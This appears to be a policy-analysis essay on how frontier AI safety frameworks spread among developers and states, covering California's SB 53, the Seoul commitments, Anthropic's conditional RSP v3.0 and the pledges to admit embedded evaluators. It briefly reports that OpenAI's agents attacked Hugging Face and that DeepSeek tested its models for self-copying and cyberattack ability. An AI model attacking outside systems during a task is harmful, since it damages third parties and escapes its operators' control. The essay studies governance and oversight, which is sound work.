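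In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how new laws such as California's would affect companies' practices or actual harm. Results from parts of the EU's AI Act will take longer, because the EU has postponed some of the Act's requirements.

California's law produces evidence as it operates, but other states can't read all of it. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so a legislator in another state can read a company's published framework but not what it told California about the risks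 it found.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), argues that producing evidence is one of the law's main purposes. It presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose their reasoning, and uses the disclosures to write better rules later. If that works, the law's first results will be information about AI risks rather than proof that the law reduces those risks.

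New York and Illinois had already passed laws similar to California's when Ziosi and her co-authors published their report in November 2026. They were still advising California on basic choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The two states therefore acted before California had settled choices that will affect how well its law works.

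California was also changing the rules under study, first with the audit laws of September 2026 and then with the November proposals for state safety standards. If the first thorough evaluation of Senate Bill 53 appears in 2028, it may describe rules that California has since replaced, and evaluators will have trouble separating the effects of those rules from those of the audits. A follower could avoid the problem by waiting until California's rules stop changing, but there is no sign of when they will.

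### Who is able to read the results

Even good data would be of little use to officials who couldn't interpret them. Shipan and Volden are particularly concerned about complex policies and about institutions that can't build up expertise. Both concerns apply here. Ziosi and her co-authors observe that AI companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues find that some public institutions struggle to build enough expertise themselves.

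The people who have this knowledge move between regulators and AI companies. One of Ziosi's co-authors has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI. The first move should make California better at interpreting what companies send it. It doesn't help a small state without such an office, which may have to rely on California's interpretation or the companies' own.

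Followers also have mixed incentives to study a leader's results. A developer deciding whether to copy a rival's safeguards has the staff and a strong commercial reason to judge them correctly, but it may not be able to see the rival's data. A legislator may care more about who supports a law than about how it has performed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes how the US federal government has actively opposed state laws on frontier AI. A state official facing that opposition could reasonably spend more time on a law's legal defence than on its safety record.

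### The results that come early

A defender of the waiting explanation could accept nearly all of this and reply that followers never expected proof of fewer catastrophes, and may have been watching for whether companies could comply, whether the text contained mistakes and whether the law survived. Followers can learn these things early. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's law in December 2025, before the law took effect, so other states could see almost at once that at least one large developer could produce the document. By late 2026 the law had lasted most of a year despite federal opposition, and California was adding to it. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

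The reply makes it more plausible that followers wait for a leader's results, especially on the plain duty to publish a framework, but it also means that such waiting can explain only a short delay. A follower can find drafting mistakes by reading the bill, and it can learn within a few months whether companies manage to publish a document. A state that held back for two years must have been waiting for something slower, or not waiting for results at all. Illinois had no early results to watch when it required yearly outside audits, because no state had tried them.

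Rules that require little also produce early results most easily. Americans for Responsible Innovation recalled Newsom conceding that Senate Bill 53 "does a little, not enough". If companies comply easily, that may be because the law requires little more than they were already doing, and it may survive because few of them have a reason to fight it. Easy compliance and survival would therefore make even a useless law look successful. A stricter law might do more good and still look worse in its first year, because followers could see the complaints about its cost but not the accidents it had prevented.

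## When developers adopted safety frameworks, and what prompted them

Company frameworks allow a fairly direct test of whether followers wait for a leader's results, because the date of the leader's first big result is known. Anthropic published its framework on 19 September 2023 and first applied the framework's stricter safeguards to a model in May 2025. A rival that wanted to see how a framework would change the handling of a real model would have had to wait those 20 months, but by then ten of the eleven followers had published their own frameworks.

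Those ten may still have learned from Anthropic, since smaller results came out earlier. But seven of them published within weeks of an international AI summit, which suggests that the summits influenced the timing more than Anthropic did.

### The order of publication

The table gives the date of each company's first framework, counting drafts and trial versions.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Nearest outside event |
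|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – | UK AI Safety Summit, six weeks later |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 | UK summit and the firing and return of its chief executive, both in November |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul summit, the same month |
| Magic | Summer 2024 | 9–11 | Seoul summit, though Magic had not yet signed its pledge |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | 9–11 | Seoul summit |
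| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, the same month |
| G42 | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 | Paris summit |
| NVIDIA | Between mid-March and December 2025 | 18–27 | None close; it signed the Seoul pledge in February 2025 |

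The date of NVIDIA's framework is the least certain. METR listed NVIDIA among the companies without a framework in mid-March 2025 but included its framework in the December survey. The rest of the sequence agrees with a count by Bengio and colleagues, who found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. If the total was 12, at most five companies had one at the start of the year, and the table lists five by then.

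The date for xAI depends on whether its draft counts as a framework. If it doesn't, xAI's first framework is the version of 20 August 2025, which came three months after Anthropic's stricter safeguards. Nine of the eleven followers, instead of ten, would then have published before those safeguards.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic, when little was known about how Anthropic's was working. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), Anthropic's chief executive told the governments and companies gathered in Britain on 1 November that the policy was "just a first attempt" and almost certainly imperfect, and that he expected to learn a great deal once the company began to carry it out. He still encouraged other companies and countries to build on the idea in a "race to the top".

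The only result he could report was how much work the framework had taken. He had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on it for three months, and a co-founder had spent half of theirs. Several teams had needed to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of being ready for more dangerous models. A rival could use this to plan its own framework, but OpenAI had started before he gave the speech. On 26 October, 37 days after Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI described a Preparedness Framework that it was developing, in an update written for the same summit, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

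The October update also shows that OpenAI was already working on its framework when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, so the firing can't have prompted that work. Altman returned within days. When OpenAI released the framework a month later, VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces Preparedness Framework to track and mitigate AI risks* mentioned the criticism of how the company had handled the affair. The crisis may have made OpenAI keener to publish before the end of the year.

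It is harder to say whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic, because both companies had heard the idea from others. ARC Evals, a research group that later became METR, had proposed this kind of policy, and Anthropic (2023) thanked the group for inspiring its own. The British government was also recommending "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI presented its October update as progress on voluntary commitments it had made in July, two months before Anthropic's policy appeared, so it might have written a framework that autumn even if Anthropic had not.

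In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it published its policy because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt one. This resembles the invented example of two developers, in which going first is worthwhile only if the rival follows soon. Anthropic had some reason to expect others to follow soon, since the British summit was six weeks away and governments were already asking companies about their safety plans.

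Google DeepMind was third, publishing its framework in May 2024, just before the summit in Seoul. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) groups these three frameworks as a first wave. The three companies competed directly for customers and researchers, and they adopted their frameworks within eight months of one another. This timing is consistent with copying or competition, but also with all three responding to the same research group and summits.

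### The Seoul promise and the Paris deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and included Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish its framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also set out what a framework should contain. A company had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how it had chosen them. It had to describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. It also had to let outsiders see how it was carrying out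 these promises, except for details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The commitments were voluntary and included no penalty for missing the deadline.

Three of the 16 companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already had frameworks. Of the other 13, Naver published one during the summer. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025, and xAI published a draft that month. The remaining six did not publish a framework of the kind they had promised.

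The concentration in February is hard to explain without the deadline. Nine frameworks appeared in the roughly 19 months between the Seoul summit and December 2025. An even pace would have been about one every two months, but six appeared in February. Anthropic's regime produced no striking news that winter that could have persuaded all six companies at once. METR's *Published company policies* dates the regime's most recent major revision to the previous October. That revision gave later followers a better document to copy, but they could have copied it in November, so it does little to explain the February cluster.

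Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had been able to watch Anthropic for 17 months before they adopted frameworks in February 2025. Seeing it keep releasing capable models with a framework in force may have made some of them more comfortable. But this evidence had been available for most of 2024 and became no clearer in February, which weakens the case that they were waiting for Anthropic's results.

These companies also decided sooner than the 17 months suggest. They announced their intention when they signed in Seoul, eight months after Anthropic's policy appeared and five months after OpenAI's. Nobody outside Anthropic had then seen a model reach the level that required stronger protection, and Anthropic had not finished defining the safeguards for the next level. The signatories therefore had very little evidence when they committed to writing frameworks, and most took nearly all the time the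 deadline allowed.

Magic, a Californian start-up that wants to automate programming, is the only clear case of a company publishing a safety framework before it had promised to. It published in the summer of 2024 and signed the commitments only on 7 February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers that never signed, had not published frameworks by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert assessment of nine AI companies.

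This comparison suggests that the promise mattered, but companies already inclined to write a framework would have been more willing to sign, and some would probably have published without the summit. The evidence that the promise affected when companies published is stronger than the evidence that it affected whether they published at all, because a general willingness to write safety plans would not by itself make six companies finish in the same month.

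### The reasons that followers gave

Most of the signatories explained themselves in short statements, collected in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Amazon's general counsel described the commitments as the result of several years' work on global norms, and G42's technology chief referred to a "collective responsibility". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought companies had to adapt their frameworks to keep up with science and society's expectations. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw the agreement as a foundation for national regulation.

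None of the companies' statements gives evidence that Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework had worked. Anna Makanju of OpenAI came closest when she mentioned her own company's framework as an example of the practices the commitments would promote. The language of norms and shared responsibility fits imitation better than learning, and the remark about regulation fits a company preparing for a law. Still, press statements are weak evidence about motives, because a company is unlikely to admit publicly that it is following a competitor and might not mention what it had learned from one either.

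On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a report on its progress towards the promises it had made at the British and Korean summits, which it said it had prepared ahead of the Paris meeting. The same day, NVIDIA, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the original signatories were expected to share their work before the summit began the following Monday. The new signatories were therefore promising to publish within a weekend, and only Magic already had a framework.

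### The signatories that did not publish

In December 2025, six of the twenty signatories still had nothing that METR could index: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM had a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung had a document that covers only AI running on its own devices.

Inflection's case shows that a statement made at signing can reveal little. Its co-founder Reid Hoffman told the British government in May 2024 that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in Paris. Zhipu's chief executive spoke of a crucial responsibility to make AI safe.

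Two years after Seoul, little had changed. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai) and recommended that Mistral publish one. Its reviewers concluded that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks from frontier models and sometimes dismiss them. Its index did not assess the other four companies, and METR's list includes no framework from any of them.

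Some of the six may have thought the promise no longer applied to them. The commitments cover only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer that falls behind can argue that it has no frontier model. This argument is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which are among the leading developers in their regions.

These companies also provide a second test of the waiting explanation. If they had been waiting for proof that a serious framework was workable, Anthropic's release of May 2025 and its favourable report the following February should have encouraged them. But adoption slowed after that release. NVIDIA's may have been the only new framework, and none of the holdouts that the index assessed had published one by the following June.

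Mistral, Zhipu and several other holdouts release open-weight models, so they might have learned very little from Anthropic's success with its safeguards. But releasing open weights does not explain why they had no framework at all. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models when it promised a framework in 2024, and it published one on time.

### Chinese developers

Three of the six signatories without a framework are Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two Chinese developers in the 2026 index that had not signed, had no framework either. They have, however, made collective safety promises and already worked under rules that American developers did not face.

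*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces those rules to August 2023, a month before Anthropic's policy. Since then, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before releasing public AI services that could influence opinion. The assessment mainly covers matters such as political content, discrimination and users' rights. A company can pass it without stating what it would do if a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon.

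In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and set up procedures for handling vulnerabilities. Pistillo describes the initiative as similar to the Seoul commitments and notes that the companies also agreed to define realistic baselines for safety risks. In July 2025, an updated version added a promise to pay more attention to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

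The nearest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety framework appeared the same month. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Under the framework, a developer should strengthen its protections and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line". Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything. According to Zhang and colleagues, the two organisations intended it as an example for developers to adopt.

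Some Chinese companies may be doing more safety testing than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not released the results. Outsiders can't tell which findings would lead it to delay a model.

The timing suggests that Chinese developers look mainly to their own government. Seventeen companies signed at once through a state-supported body, and their promises followed the state's priorities. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed much of the companies' ratings to Chinese regulation, and criticised the companies for leaving questions of extreme risk to the authorities. If this is right, another year of good results from Anthropic would probably matter less than a new requirement from Beijing. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to maintain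 frameworks with thresholds.

### What California's law added

California began requiring developers to publish a framework on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published one to comply with the law 13 days earlier. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic noted that other labs had voluntarily adopted practices like its own, and that the law now required them of the largest developers. It kept its original policy as a separate, voluntary document, which could go further than the law required.

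xAI also wrote a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework to comply with the Californian law, according to Longterm Wiki's *xAI*, a reference page. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework in May 2026, according to TensorFeed, a news site. With separate documents, a company can revise its voluntary policy freely while keeping its legal document within the statute. Adoption is also harder to date, since a single company can now have two frameworks with different start dates and different promises.

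By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks or updated their old ones. The Future of Life Institute linked this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. For Anthropic, at least, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, because its framework was dated less than two weeks before the legal duty began.

But all five companies already had frameworks. California's law applies to very large frontier developers, and those companies had published voluntarily before it took effect. The law led them to revise and add documents, but none of the holdouts in the index published a first framework in the law's first five months. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and followed existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. The frameworks therefore also influenced the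 law.

Some companies may also have published early because they expected a law to require safety frameworks. Amodei told the British summit that policies like his were meant as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. But none of the followers gave this as its main reason, and the Paris deadline is enough to explain when most of them published.

### Who signed the European code

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers covered by the EU's AI Act can use the code to show that they are meeting the Act's obligations, and those that refuse to sign have to show it another way. The code requires developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework before putting those models on the European market. The framework must sort risks into measurable levels, including at least one that none of the developer's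 current models has reached.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta declined, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, an online reference guide. Mistral also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers frameworks.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice but has a public safety framework, while Mistral signed the code but has not published a framework. Under the code, signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain, so the regulator could hold a framework that the public has never seen. Anyone who relies on publication dates may therefore record a company as a holdout after it has started to follow the rules.

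The code's effect on existing frameworks is uncertain, and the dates of their revisions are weak evidence of it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists when five developers issued the versions in force that autumn: OpenAI on 15 April, Anthropic on 14 May, Meta on 14 July, xAI on 20 August and Google DeepMind on 22 September. Three of the five came in the eleven weeks after the code was published, but one was Meta's, and Meta was about to reject the code. Drafts had also been circulating since the previous winter, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have anticipated the code in their earlier revisions.

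In one case, a framework's content gives a better clue to what prompted it. The code singles out four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation of people. Few company frameworks cover manipulation, and METR's December 2025 comparison lists it only for Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Google DeepMind's September framework covers all four dangers, and Google had just signed the code. The match is closer than one would expect if the company had copied Anthropic, whose framework at the time did not include manipulation among its main dangers. Google DeepMind may still have had its own reasons for adding manipulation.

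### Publishing a framework and adopting its substance

Counting each framework as one adoption overstates how much some followers adopted. METR looked for nine elements in each framework, and six companies had all of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The table shows which elements the other six lacked in December 2025.

| Developer | Elements present | Elements missing |
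|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 of 9 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 of 9 | Conditions for halting deployment; drawing out full abilities in tests |
| xAI | 6 of 9 | Conditions for halting development; drawing out full abilities; timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 of 9 | Capability thresholds; security for model weights; conditions for halting development; drawing out full abilities |
| NVIDIA | 5 of 9 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; drawing out full abilities; timing of tests |
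| Cohere | 4 of 9 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment or development; drawing out full abilities; timing of tests |

Publishing late doesn't explain these differences. The six companies that published around the Paris summit range from four elements to all nine, and Naver, which published early, has fewer than Amazon. The common deadline apparently led companies to publish at the same time, but not to include the same elements. The counts are for the versions in force in late 2025, which gives an advantage to companies that had revised their frameworks by then.

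The presence of an element also doesn't show how demanding it is. Meta's and G42's frameworks have all nine elements but track only biological or chemical dangers and cyberattacks. They don't cover the automation of AI research, which the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon do. Cohere's concerns also differ, and include child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had similarly told the British government in 2024 that companies should concentrate on the problems most likely to occur, and had welcomed the attention to misinformation, data security and bias.

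The three companies without capability thresholds had all promised in the Seoul commitments to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The commitments allow companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk, so the three may not all have broken their promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded nine days after the Paris summit began that most of the original signatories had not met all their commitments. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them, although Meta and xAI had published frameworks.

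xAI's later record shows how far a framework can be from the practice it describes. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, on the basis of the company's own survey response. The institute's reviewers found the following summer that no procedure connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, and they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They gave xAI a D for its framework. Zhipu and Alibaba, which had no published framework, received a D minus.

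These differences make it less likely that the followers were learning from results. A company that had studied the leader's framework and found that it worked would presumably have adopted its central parts, above all the thresholds that determine when stronger safeguards apply. Several followers left out some of those parts, as one would expect if they mainly needed a framework by a certain date. The omissions could also mean that they disagreed with Anthropic about which risks matter, as Gomez's statement suggests Cohere did.

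Learning from a leader is more plausible for the safeguards themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger protection because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic released its model first, in May, so the other two could have learned from its experience. But OpenAI also had its own evidence. It had revised its framework in April and, before Anthropic's release, had warned that one of its systems was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It would have needed stronger safeguards for its next models even if Anthropic had never released a model with them.

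## Developers' commitments that depend on what rivals do

Conditional commitments are safety promises that become stronger or weaker depending on what rivals do. A developer can make them whether or not anyone has shown that the safeguards work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each reserved some right to relax their frameworks if a competitor goes ahead with weaker protection. In 2026 Anthropic went further and made its most demanding future safeguards depend largely on other companies.

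### Why a developer would make a conditional promise

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that could help someone build a weapon. Each can choose light safeguards or strict ones, which take time to build and drive away some customers. The invented numbers in the table show what each outcome is worth to a company that cares about both its business and public safety.

| | Rival has strict safeguards | Rival has light safeguards |
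|---|---|---|
| Company has strict safeguards | 5 | 0 |
| Company has light safeguards | 3 | 2 |

If the rival uses strict safeguards, the company gets 5 from strict safeguards and 3 from light ones, so it should be strict too. If the rival uses light safeguards, the company gets 2 from light safeguards and 0 from strict ones, because being strict loses it customers while the public is still exposed to the rival's model. As in the earlier example of two developers considering a framework, the outcome is stable if both are strict or both are light. Both companies already believe the safeguards work, so a successful trial would not by itself move them from the worse outcome, where both are light, to the better one.

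A company can protect itself by promising to adopt strict safeguards only if its rival does. That promise is worth 5 or 2, depending on the rival, whereas an unconditional promise could be worth 0. But if two companies both make the conditional promise, each can wait for the other to go first, and both can keep their light safeguards without breaking their word.

The outcome also depends on what the promise requires when a company can't see its rival's safeguards. If two companies each keep strict safeguards until they see the other using light ones, both will stay strict and get 5 each. If they each keep light safeguards until they see the other using strict ones, both will stay light and get only 2 each, although their preferences are the same as in the first case. A company that knows nothing about its rival's safeguards should choose strict ones only if it thinks the rival is more likely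 than not to have strict ones too.

### Anthropic's clauses from 2023 to 2026

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's condition grew. In the first policy, of September 2023, it was a footnote about an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have met this condition.

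Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although the company still described the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

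Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with less demanding ones and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the two-company example, Anthropic has moved from being strict until it sees that its rival is light towards being light until it sees that its rival is strict. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.

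Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep records of all its critical development work, and publish reports on the risks. Its recommendation for the industry is much harder to meet. Every frontier developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe.

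An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic would have to do more because of what its competitors do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
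| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To reduce overall risk at least as much as they do | Yes |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or beat it | Not necessarily |

In a close race where some competitors are careful and others are not, only the third promise could apply, and it does not commit Anthropic to a delay. Yet the company rewrote the policy mainly because it feared such a race.

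The second promise is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive company could keep it from taking effect. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards and being able to prove it, the chance that all four do is about 41 per cent.

The third promise, to match a better safeguard, comes closest to learning from a leader's results. Anthropic would have to be convinced that the competitor's measure reduced risk and was affordable, not just that the competitor had adopted it. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and competitors may not publish enough for it to make that judgment.

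### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic mainly argued that a developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, so it was acting on what it expected competitors to do, without waiting for any of them to break a promise.

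Williams and Freund summarise further reasons given by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky also considered sufficient regulation unlikely. Anthropic could have solved the problem by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

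Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could formally keep the promise but use the exception for competitors' behaviour, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers. They preferred the third option, and welcomed the new risk reports, due every three to six months, partly because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

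They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptably high but justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. These would burden Anthropic relatively little even if no competitor followed.

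Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund agree that many people believed this and that Anthropic failed to correct them. This matters beyond the company's reputation because, in the two-company example, each company is strict only if it expects the other to be, and a company that has withdrawn one promise is harder to rely on for the next. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise it would not have kept gave competitors no real assurance either. That is a good reason to state the condition prominently, as version 3.0 does, but Anthropic had the same reason to do so in 2023.

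### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since its April 2025 revision. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

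Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society much less good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and so described these safeguards as recommendations for the industry. A year later, Anthropic drew a similar distinction between company plans and industry recommendations.

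OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, so how far it can lower them depends on the least careful company. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with 3. OpenAI could then go as low as 4 and still be the more protective of the two. The main obstacle would be its promise not to increase overall risk meaningfully, and OpenAI itself would decide whether the change did so.

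### Whether weakening spreads like strengthening

These conditions make it easier for developers to loosen safeguards than to tighten them. OpenAI may consider lowering its requirements if even one competitor is careless. If a careful competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it. Anthropic also promises to delay a model until it has caught up, but only if all its relevant competitors are careful. If every developer used rules like these, a single new entrant with a powerful model and few safeguards could release the others from some of their obligations.

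Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind added a similar condition within four months, and OpenAI did so within six. No developer had by then relaxed a safeguard under such a condition and reported the results. The dates don't prove that the companies copied one another, because all three faced the same competitors and could have reached the same idea independently.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises, especially promises to pause, without publishing more in return. There is no good evidence so far that any did. Several competitors updated their frameworks in the following months, but they were also preparing for legal duties in California and Europe. A competitor that wanted to weaken a promise would have had little reason to name Anthropic's decision as the cause, so the lack of a public admission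 is only weak evidence that none did.

Amodei has described how recruiting can spread stronger practices. He says many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this account and mostly approves, but he worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which could lead competitors to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Even on Amodei's account, competitors are responding to losing a recruit and don't need to know whether the practice has made anyone safer.

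### The pledges to admit outside evaluators

In September 2026, OpenAI matched a promise by Anthropic almost immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so safety work could keep up. As a first step, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these embedded evaluators would check whether a company followed the practices it claimed to, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

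Anthropic committed to this step without requiring competitors to do the same. Altman called it a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He made the pledge on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared.

Neither company had an embedded evaluator working yet, so Altman could not have been waiting for Anthropic's results. He may have wanted to avoid looking less responsible than his main competitor, particularly since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. But he also said that pacing AI development had been a major subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. The attack may have made both companies receptive to the same idea. If so, Amodei's essay affected which day OpenAI made the pledge more than whether it was willing to make it.

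### What the evaluators were allowed to do

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days after the pledge. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

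Accenture's independence is open to question. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic's Amodei had wanted evaluators to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors.

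Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it only removed confidential information. If the unnamed sources are right, competition led both companies to pledge openness and then, within a month, to try to limit it.

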